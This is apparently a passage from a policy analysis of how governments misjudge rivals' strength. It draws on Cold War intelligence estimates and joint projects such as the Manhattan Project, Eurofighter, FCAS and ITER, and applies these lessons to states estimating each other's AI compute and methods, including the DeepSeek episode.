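In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird attribute the American overestimate of Soviet missile strength to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, Soviet boasting and the interests of the American armed services. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles. In a paper that June, the CIA accepted this as fact. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, made the highest forecasts, and the Army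 and Navy made the lowest.

But analysts made their central mistake in interpreting their strongest evidence, the Soviet Union's repeated tests of its first ICBM, the SS-6. They assumed from the tests that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 worked well as a rocket but was cumbersome as a weapon, because it could not hold its fuel for long and needed a lot of ground equipment. The tests showed that the Soviet Union could build the missile, but not that its leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

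Readers could also mistake some of the early figures, which were worst cases, for predictions. Howard Stoertz, who helped write the estimates, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that they gave the earliest dates by which the Soviet Union might have arbitrarily chosen numbers of missiles, such as 100 or 500.

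By 1960, analysts had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed no operational ICBMs outside the test range. One CIA analyst estimated that a force of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, which would be hard to hide. The Air Force answered that the U-2 spy planes had missed the evidence. Neither side could settle the matter, because ruling out the missiles required photographs of everywhere they might be. The U-2s had covered only part of the Soviet Union when their flights over it ended in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot one down.

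The first successful mission of the American Corona satellite programme, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. The American intelligence estimate of June 1961 still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. That summer, better photographs showed new launch complexes under construction and nothing at many of the suspected sites.

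The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the current number of launchers to between 10 and 25. Its forecast for mid-1963 proved right. Good evidence had corrected most of the error within about a year, but the Air Force dissented from the estimate and insisted that about 50 launchers had been operational in mid-1961.

People can also overrate a rival that keeps few secrets. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to develop computers that could reason. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States. That year the US military launched a large AI programme, partly in response. By the early 1990s the Japanese project had built working machines,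 but the machines had found few commercial uses, and cheaper general-purpose computers had overtaken them. Japanese researchers had published their plans and many of their results, so hidden capability had little to do with the Americans' mistake. The Americans had treated an ambitious plan as a likely outcome, and it took years for the error to become clear.

### Underrated rivals

By contrast, the CIA underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb. In October 1946 it predicted that the Soviet Union would produce one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. Steury observes that the estimates became more precise but less accurate as the analysts worked on them.

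The analysts put too much weight on uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The analysts concluded from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union had too little ore of its own for a rapid programme. They did not know that it was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

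Evidence against this conclusion had reached the analysts by early 1947. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity was used only in nuclear work, to help extract uranium metal from ore. With that much calcium, the Soviet Union could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the informant's figures, but the analysts relied on surveys of Soviet ore reserves and decided that the reserves could not sustain such a programme.

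They also used the Manhattan Project's timeline to predict Soviet progress. A June 1947 report assumed that the Soviet programme was where the American one had been in December 1942, and that it could advance no faster than the American one had. This underestimated the help the Soviets would get from captured German scientists, published American research, espionage and the knowledge that a bomb would work. As late as 1950, the CIA did not believe that spying on the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet programme.

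A test for radioactive particles finally corrected the estimate. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (2019) reports that an interim network for detecting nuclear explosions had been running routinely since the spring of 1949, and that on 9 September the CIA's director gave President Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. The timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, also shocked the United States, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

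Most analysts stopped believing in the missile gap once satellites let them count launch sites. The calcium shipments did less to correct beliefs about the bomb, because they were only an indirect sign of progress and analysts could set them aside in favour of a theory about ore. If the same holds for AI, partners will learn more from testing a member's system directly than from clues about its chips or staff.

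After the missile gap, American officials underestimated the Soviet missile force for about a decade. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, collected the long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that US defence secretaries gave to Congress from 1962 to 1971, most of which had a high and a low figure. In the 51 forecasts he could check, the midpoint exceeded the real number only twice, and even the high figure reached it only nine times. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged 67% of the number the Soviet Union eventually deployed.

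The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had led officials to underestimate Soviet forces instead. He also thought that many Americans were mirror-imaging in a new way. They believed that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities, and they assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In 1965, when the Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara saw no sign that it wanted a force as large as the American one. Within about two years it had 570, and it later had more than the United States.

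The 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be, because they come from about ten annual statements by two defence secretaries, and one mistaken belief about Soviet aims could explain most of them. Wohlstetter was also arguing against people who claimed that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat. But he did not select forecasts to suit his argument, and the underestimates were large. The Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoints of the forecast ranges, not counting those already built or visibly under construction.

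Estimates were far better for launchers the Soviet Union had already started building. On average, they came within 3% of the number completed, for both land-based and submarine-launched missiles. Officials went wrong mainly when they had to predict decisions Soviet leaders had not yet made. The September 1961 estimate gave no figures beyond mid-1963, partly because Soviet leaders themselves might not have decided how many missiles they wanted. Similarly, a member of a joint AI project could count its partners' data centres and still not know whether they would build more.

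In the 1970s the United States went from underestimating Soviet missiles to overestimating them. The American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, and some intelligence projections gave the Soviet force as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their country's ICBMs. A summary of the article on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do and that the window never existed. American estimates of Soviet missiles were therefore too high around 1960, too low for most of the next decade and then too high again, which a constant tendency to underrate rivals would not explain.

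### Overrated self

Governments seldom record where they think they stand in a race, so there is less evidence of states overrating themselves. The best comes from ten German scientists whom Britain held at Farm Hall after Germany surrendered and secretly recorded. Most of them had worked on uranium and had assumed they were ahead of the Americans. When they heard on 6 August 1945 that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was a uranium bomb. That evening he estimated that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, when tens of kilograms were enough. About a week later he gave his colleagues a much better calculation.

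The German scientists knew their own difficulties in detail but almost nothing about American progress. They seem to have concluded that what they had found hard must have defeated everyone else. Earlier research on contests of skill found that people similarly neglected the competition. But the recordings show only the scientists' views, not those of the government that chose between weapons. The scientists were also explaining a failure, and some had reason to claim that they had never really tried to build a bomb.

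Confidence in its lead did not make Germany race for the bomb. A state that believes itself far ahead may see no need to hurry. In a joint AI project, however, the same belief would make a member more likely to leave.

The CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb partly because American officials overestimated their ability to deny the Soviets the ore and equipment they needed. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, attributed the neglect of the calcium evidence to hubris. A government could make the same mistake about AI if it assumed that control over chip exports guaranteed its lead.

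### Fear and the odds of winning

In the most famous cases, states overrated their rivals. These cases give only mixed support to the claim that secrecy breaks up joint projects. In the two-member example with fixed shares, a member with true odds of 70% would gain by leaving. But if it overrates its partner and puts its own odds at 40%, it expects only 40 − 15 = 25 from leaving, so it keeps its share of 50 and the project survives.

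The same error can also make the member afraid that its partner will leave first. Suppose that a partner with a head start would reduce the member's odds to 20%, worth 20 − 15 = 5. If p is the chance that the partner breaks away, staying is worth

50 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 50 − 45p.

A member that thinks it has a 40% chance of winning the race can expect a payoff of 25 from leaving now, so it leaves only if it thinks p, the chance that its partner will break away, is above 56%. A member that thinks the race is even can expect 35, so it leaves if p is above 33%. Overrating the partner therefore makes a member less willing to leave at any given p. But a member that thinks its partner is strong may also think the partner is more likely to break away, and if p rises enough, the member leaves to avoid being left behind.

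In the historical cases, fear usually made governments build faster. *Are you really in a race?* argues that mistaken fear of Germany may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade, and that fear of a missile gap brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would otherwise have happened. Bird and Bird report that the United States responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961 the United States was actually ahead, with about forty operational ICBMs to the Soviet Union's handful.

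The overrated rivals in these cases were outsiders. Fear of an outsider can hold partners together. For example, fear of Germany helped unite Britain and the United States when they pooled their atomic research during the Second World War. A joint project that overrated an outside rival might become more united but also take more risks to finish first.

States can be less willing to compete with a rival that looks too strong to beat than with one that looks beatable. In *Rivals, But No "Race"*, Wohlstetter (1974) points out that McNamara decided against a large missile defence for American cities because the Soviet Union had so many missiles and could add more. In the 1950s the United States had spent heavily on air defences, partly because planners expected it to take longer for the Soviet Union to develop missiles that could bypass them. This pattern fits the claim that a state is more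 likely to leave a joint project when it underrates its partners.

### Which errors people remember

These cases cannot show how often states misjudge their rivals, because historians and officials pay more attention to dramatic mistakes than to accurate estimates. The missile gap became famous because it figured in congressional hearings and a presidential election. Wohlstetter argued that its fame led commentators to keep saying that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, and so to overlook a decade in which it underestimated them.

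Even estimates that people remember as failures were partly accurate. In 1959 a panel advising the CIA correctly judged the weights of the Soviet SS-6 missile and its warhead, and concluded from the small number of tests that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. The panel still overestimated how many missiles would follow, and a list of famous errors would include only that mistake.

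Lists of mistaken races have the same weakness. *Are you really in a race?* warns against racing on a false belief, so most of its examples are of governments that did so, although it also mentions cases where governments underrated a rival or judged one correctly. A fair test would collect every estimate of a certain type before checking any of them. The study of Canadian intelligence forecasts described earlier comes close to this, as does Wohlstetter's study. Wohlstetter found much larger errors, perhaps because many of the forecasts he studied covered several years, while few of the Canadian ones covered more than a year.

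## Have partners left joint projects because they overrated going alone?

Overconfidence explains a state's exit from a joint project only if the state expected to do well alone, had too little evidence for that expectation, and would have stayed if it had judged its prospects properly. A government can misjudge its rivals and still stay, and one that leaves might have done so over control, cost or security even with an accurate view of its chances.

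The closest evidence comes from joint projects in other technologies. Britain and the United States cooperated on the atomic bomb, with interruptions, from 1941 to 1946. Two European programmes to build a joint fighter aircraft broke up, one in 1985 and the other in 2026. The United States left ITER, an international fusion reactor, in 1998 and decided to return about four years later.

### Britain keeps its distance

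In the summer of 1941, British atomic research was ahead of American. A committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported in July that a bomb was feasible. One member, Mark Oliphant, told an American scientist that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. The historian Andrew Brown recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, President Roosevelt's chief science advisers, at first wondered whether the work should continue. They changed their minds. OSTI's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, part of a US Department of Energy history, describes how Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October.

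Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill suggesting that they "correspond or converse" about the subject. The International Churchill Society (2013) dates Churchill's agreement to December. That year the British government also turned down proposals from Bush and Conant for closer cooperation. Brown says the British were cool to the idea because they felt ahead in the science and because imperialism blinded them to the economic realities.

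The British were ahead, but they overestimated how long their lead would last. When several of their scientists visited the United States early in 1942, the momentum of the American programme astonished them. In July John Anderson, the minister who oversaw Britain's work, warned Churchill that this work was "a dwindling asset". Britain still had something to contribute to a merger, he wrote, but would soon have little or nothing.

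This case comes closest to a state overrating what it could do alone. Better information also seems to have changed British policy, since Anderson was arguing for a merger nine months after Roosevelt's letter. Secrecy explains part of the error, because Oliphant, who had toured the United States, was one of the few people in Britain who understood how much atomic research the Americans had already begun. But the larger mistake was about money and industry, where the American advantage was no secret.

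Britain had also declined to join a project, which is different from leaving one. A state that declines has not seen its partner's work from the inside and gives up no share it already holds, so it can make this mistake more easily than a member can. It may also just want to wait. The United States was still neutral in October 1941, which may have made Britain cautious whatever it thought of its own lead.

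### The Americans shut Britain out

By late 1942 the Americans had a stronger programme than the British. In October Bush and Conant persuaded Roosevelt that the United States should develop the bomb independently. The United States then stopped sharing information with Britain on bomb design, plutonium, heavy-water production and one of the main methods of separating uranium. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012) quotes Conant's argument that working independently would make secrecy easier to control. It adds that he and Bush suspected Britain of seeking postwar scientific and commercial prestige. In a telegram of 16 February 1943 (*Hopkins Papers*), Churchill complained to Roosevelt's assistant Harry Hopkins that the American War Department wanted British results but refused to share its own.

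The Americans thought they could manage without Britain, and they were largely right. The committee in charge had accepted that restricting exchange with Britain might slow the work. In March 1943 it decided that British help would benefit some parts of the project after all, which suggests the Americans had slightly overrated going alone. But their main motives were security and suspicion of British commercial aims.

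Churchill asked what Britain would need to build a bomb without American help. A plant producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a day would cost up to £50 million to build, and a plutonium reactor would take up to five years. The programme would also need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably finish too late to affect the war. His advisers unanimously recommended first trying again to win American cooperation. A realistic estimate of what going alone would require therefore pushed Britain towards a joint project, as the theory predicts.

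In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged the British programme, code-named Tube Alloys, into the Manhattan Project. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. But the US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. Britain probably got worse terms because it had hesitated in 1941 and so joined as the junior partner in work it had once led.

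In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it, according to the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Roosevelt died the following April, and the promise did not bind his successors. For a time, American officials could not find their copy. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American atomic research.

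The McMahon Act is the clearest case of exit in this history, because the strongest member, the United States, withdrew from a project that had already succeeded. The United States did not overrate its ability to continue alone, since it had already built and used the bomb. Security was one motive. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, was arrested six months before the act. The exit also fits the commitment problem described earlier, in which a promise to share no longer constrains a member once the project has made that member much stronger.

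American officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. If they had known the real date, they might have valued their British partner more, but they might equally have guarded their secrets more closely. The error therefore does little to explain why the United States left the joint project.

Britain now had to go alone. A secret Cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The test did not restore American cooperation, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device a month later. Full exchange resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and the launch of Sputnik had alarmed Washington. Showing what it could do may have improved Britain's terms, but the alarm over Sputnik may have mattered more.

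### France leaves the European fighter

In 1983 Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began planning a joint fighter for the mid-1990s. France had a fallback from the start, as Ritchie (2025) shows in *Eurofighter Typhoon*, an official history for the Royal Air Force. The French manufacturer Dassault was already developing an experimental fighter, and it had sold about 1,500 of its Mirage jets abroad. British officials recognised that only France could realistically choose to build its own aircraft instead.

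The partners could not agree on what to build. Four wanted a fighter mainly for air combat, while France put more weight on attacking ground targets and later asked for an aircraft that could fly from carriers. France first favoured a weight of 8.5 tonnes, and Britain's military advisers wanted about 10.5. In July 1984 the defence ministers settled on 9.5 tonnes, but four of the five aircraft companies doubted that a fighter that light could meet the air forces' requirements. France also wanted a less powerful engine than the others did, which would have suited a design its own engine-maker was considering.

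The partners argued just as bitterly over control. France asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director, which the British defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, considered French domination of the project. Dassault said it could not share technical information until the governments committed to a programme that Dassault would lead. Negotiators met in Turin on 1 August 1985, and early the next morning Britain, West Germany and Italy signed an agreement without France. Spain joined them in September. Their aircraft became the Eurofighter Typhoon, and France built the Rafale.

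France was right to think it could build a fighter alone, but it was too optimistic about the cost and about finding new partners. Ritchie reports that the Rafale cost France far more than it had expected, and that Spain rebuffed French approaches in 1987 and 1988. A better cost forecast might have helped those in Paris who wanted collaboration. The French prime minister told Margaret Thatcher that President Mitterrand strongly favoured a joint aircraft but that France's "technicians" did not, so the French state did not necessarily share Dassault's confidence.

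But an accurate forecast would not have settled who led the project or how much the aircraft weighed. In July 1983, two years before the break, the head of Britain's defence sales predicted that France would demand design leadership and an engine based on a French one, as its behaviour in earlier joint aircraft projects suggested. France's wish for control therefore predated anything it could have learned about its prospects during the talks.

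France may have had good reason to leave even if it wasn't overconfident. Heseltine estimated that a national fighter would cost 15–20% more to develop than a joint one. A country could sensibly pay that if an aircraft built to its own requirements was worth that much more to it than a compromise. His estimate of the extra cost may have been too high, because he said little about the large cost of managing a project among several governments.

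Ritchie writes mainly from British records, which are full of suspicion that France was stalling to sell more Mirages. The French journal article *L'European Fighter Aircraft* gives a similar explanation, attributing the outcome to unreconciled military needs and the difficulty of balancing national sovereignty with cooperation. Secrecy about capability played little part. France's demands had influence because its partners knew it could go alone.

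### A second fighter, and a claim to build it alone

France and Germany had much the same dispute over the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which they launched in 2017, with Spain also taking part. Its fighter was to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from around 2040. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* gives an estimated cost of €80–100 billion. Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, but it quarrelled with Airbus, Germany's lead contractor, over control, revenue and access to technology. Dassault said it had the expertise to develop a fighter "from A to Z" and refused to give Airbus patents or sensitive information.

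According to the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, the governments' needs also differed. Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026) reports that he said in February that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from a carrier, while Germany did not. President Macron's office replied that these needs had been part of the plan from the start. *Coalition of the Unwilling* (Tran, 2026) reports that on 4 March Dassault's chairman, Eric Trappier, told Airbus to accept Dassault's management of the fighter or see the project die.

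In June, France and Germany gave up on the joint fighter. Rose (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, blames the rivalry between the two companies. Afterwards, a reporter asked Trappier whether France could build its own fighter, as it had after leaving the Eurofighter project. According to a report carried by Euronext, he answered, "We can do it alone, that's possible, or we can find partners," but added that he was not saying France necessarily had the money.

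Trappier's claim is weak evidence of overconfidence. Dassault built the Rafale, so it may be right about its own engineering ability, and a company that wants to lead a project has good reason to say it could do without its partner. The claim also can't be checked yet, because it depends on a national programme that the French government had not launched when he spoke.

Germany was less confident but still agreed to end the project. According to finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026), its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said on 7 November that German industry could not build such an aircraft alone. He said Germany could instead join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, as the British prime minister had offered Merz in October, or Airbus could develop an aircraft with other European partners. Pistorius expected a decision by the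 end of March 2027.

The German case shows that the simple exit calculation is incomplete, because it compares a member's share only with what the member expects to get alone. A state that is unlikely to succeed alone may still leave if it expects better terms from another group. In AI, such a state could overrate its new partners' chances even if it judges its own quite accurately.

Jean-Pierre Maulny, a think-tank researcher quoted in SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud*, traces the failure to a political decision in July 2017, when the governments chose an equal division of responsibilities under French leadership without asking whether it could work. He argues that they should have given Dassault a larger share of the fighter because it had more expertise. On his account, the partners' abilities were openly unequal, so they would have learned little from a test of their capabilities.

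### Leaving ITER without going alone

The United States helped start ITER, a joint project to build a nuclear fusion reactor. According to the National Academies, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to withdraw in 1998. Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* gives the estimated cost of $10 billion as the reason, and AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) adds concerns about project management.

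Confidence in going alone explains little about the American withdrawal from ITER. Congress had twice refused to pay for a new American tokamak in the preceding decade, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*. The United States kept studying a national alternative, but CORDIS's *US to pin its nuclear fusion hopes on ITER* reports that a few years later the Department of Energy was planning to drop it and rely on ITER. The American government seems to have decided that the next step in fusion was not worth the price, either alone or with partners.

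Europe, Russia and Japan carried on with a slightly less ambitious design that halved the expected cost to $5 billion. In January 2003 the Bush administration announced that it would rejoin the negotiations, expecting to pay about 10% of the construction costs. Domestic politics also shaped the return, since officials linked it to a programme to develop hydrogen cars. The exit had not ruined American prospects in fusion, and the partners were willing to take the United States back.

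The original worry about cost was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* notes that in July 2024 the project announced another $5.2 billion in costs and put off full operation until 2039. The United States had contributed more than $2.9 billion by then.

### Belief against the other motives

In the atomic and fighter cases, confidence in going alone mattered mainly because it gave states bargaining power. The United States in 1942 and France in 1985 could insist on hard terms because they had a workable alternative, and neither was badly wrong about its ability to build the bomb or the fighter. These cases are better evidence that accurate knowledge of unequal strength can divide partners than that secrets or overconfidence drive them apart. Workshare and control explain the fighter disputes better than any mistaken belief does, and security concerns explain much of the American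 withdrawal from atomic cooperation.

These cases are very few, and they overlap, because the United States appears in two and France in two. They are also well known partly because cooperation failed. A government that considered leaving, worked out the cost and stayed would usually create little public record. Britain's calculation in 1943 gives an idea of what such a decision looks like, but nobody has counted how many governments have made one.

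None of these projects offered the kind of winner-take-all prize that people claim AI offers. France and its former partners each ended up with a fighter. The atomic bomb came closest to such a prize, but the American monopoly lasted only four years, and Britain still thought a bomb worth having when it came third. A state leaving one of these projects therefore had to judge whether it could afford to build the technology alone, whereas a state leaving an AI project would have to judge whether it could finish first. The only judgement about rank in these cases was Britain's belief in 1941 that it was ahead, which was out of date within a year.

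Beliefs may therefore matter more in AI than in these cases, although a larger prize might also make governments check their estimates more carefully before leaving.

A state that left an AI project by mistake would probably find it harder to return, though. Britain could join the Manhattan Project in 1943 because the Americans still had a use for its physicists, and ITER's members could readmit the United States because they were not in a race that doing so might make them lose. A state that left an AI project and fell behind might have nothing its former partners needed.

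## What can states know about each other's AI?

The members of a joint AI project would have to judge what they and their partners could achieve alone. The best evidence on how well outsiders can do this comes from the United States and China, which study each other's AI closely. Project partners would face less secrecy than these rivals do, but they would have to use the same indirect methods to look for anything kept outside the project.

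### Counting chips

Compute is the easiest of the three hidden quantities to estimate, since chips are physical. An outsider can start with sales to a country by Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips. The outsider must then allow for smuggled chips, chips the country's companies rent abroad and chips the country makes itself. Each adjustment can be badly wrong.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An analyst who missed 140,000 chips would understate China's total stock by 14% if it were one million, but by nearly half if it were 300,000.

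Firms can rent computing power from chips that never enter their country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres elsewhere in Asia have been renting computing power to Chinese firms for some time. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on these rentals, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, then reportedly delayed its releases. The delay suggests that Zhipu had relied heavily on rented chips, and outsiders could see this clearly only after the supply shrank.

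Estimates of China's AI chip supply also differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Three months earlier, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS had reported that Huawei already held more than two million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That was enough for about a million of Huawei's best chips at the time, which used two dies each. Both figures could be right, because Kessler's covered a year's production and Allen's a stockpile, but they suggest very different levels of supply.

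A chip count is also a poor guide to computing power. Tom's Hardware rates Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaFLOPS (2 thousand trillion calculations a second) and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 petaFLOPS when running a finished model. On those figures, one Nvidia chip could do the work of 25 Huawei chips.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Analysts estimate their power capacity from satellite images and building permits, partly by counting the cooling equipment outside. A site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. But satellite images do not show which chips are inside, and less efficient chips would do much less computing with the same power. National electricity figures are even more misleading. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much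 electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it and the shortage of advanced chips limits how much AI computing the rest can support.

Even a complete count of a state's chips would not show how they were being used. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so monitors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. A joint project would face the same problem if a member claimed that a private data centre served only ordinary customers.

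### Working out a rival's methods

Outsiders know most about the methods behind open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.) Most leading Chinese developers publish their models this way, often with a technical report. If the report also gives the amount of training text, an outsider can estimate the computing used in the main training run with a standard rule:

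calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text.

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token (a fragment of a word). DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the same figure for V3 and marks it "confident". For OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, it lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ and marks it "speculative". It gives no figure for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5. A state that publishes its models therefore reveals more about its efficiency than one that keeps them closed.

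An outsider who can estimate both a rival's compute and its AI's performance can infer how efficient the rival's methods are. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot apparently reached nearly the same level in about six months with far less compute.

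Moonshot's researchers may have done this by finding better methods or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This comparison does not show which. The difference matters for a forecast because a developer that depends on distillation, unlike one with better methods, will slow down if its rivals block access to their models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that this explains their progress.

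Published reports may also be losing their value as evidence. The rule above leaves out post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Qian cites an estimate that this stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

Researchers can carry methods to new employers, and outsiders can follow their careers. Qian reports that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. That suggests few methods reached China this way, but one person may be enough to carry an important idea. Outsiders can learn even less about the quality of a laboratory's methods from the size of its staff. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

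States can also steal information about each other's AI that they cannot infer. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 games in which people played governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. Theft of models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. The organisers concluded that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of AI development. Games are weak evidence of how states behave, but this conclusion fits what happened when DeepSeek became famous.

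### DeepSeek in January 2025

Many Americans had thought China was far behind. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a US commission on AI, put the American lead at two or three years. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and many people expected the gap to grow.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. It nearly matched OpenAI's o1, which had been fully released only the month before. At the end of January, Epoch AI wrote that R1 rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

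Much of the alarm came from one number. DeepSeek had built R1 on top of V3, and its report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip use at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated that this covered only the final training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless took it as the cost of R1, or even of the whole programme, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

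Others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding its hardware. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not admit it because of the export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mixture of H100s, H800s and the still weaker H20s. The figures of 2,048 and 50,000 could both be true, since a company can own many more chips than it uses for one training run.

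Outsiders could check part of DeepSeek's claim. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations by 2.788 million chip-hours gives about 330 trillion calculations per second per chip. That is about a third of the H800's top speed at 16-bit precision, and a smaller share of its top speed at the lower precision DeepSeek mostly used. The claimed chip-hours were therefore plausible. Calculations like this could not show how much DeepSeek had spent on failed experiments or how many other chips it owned.

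Some of the missing facts came out in September 2025, when DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, on 512 H800 chips. The company also acknowledged that it owned some Nvidia A100 chips and had used them in early experiments. The article did not settle how many chips DeepSeek had in total.

In retrospect, DeepSeek was months behind OpenAI rather than years. R1 scores about 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and 143 for o1, from December.

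Before January 2025, many Americans overestimated their lead over China, partly because they had paid too little attention to what Chinese developers were publishing. Afterwards, some made the opposite mistake and treated one cheap training run as a sign that the lead was gone. Qian argues that many people are still shocked and suspect that China has a secret advantage that the tests do not capture. Of these two mistakes, only overestimating the lead would encourage a state to leave a joint project.

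### How far behind are China's released models?

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. More recent estimates use different tests and define the lag differently.

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. For each day of the year so far, it measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that was not clearly better than that day's best open one. The lag averaged four months, or six when the open model had to score higher than the earlier leader. The average gap in scores was 8 points. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate the leaders would take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12) to gain another 8 points.

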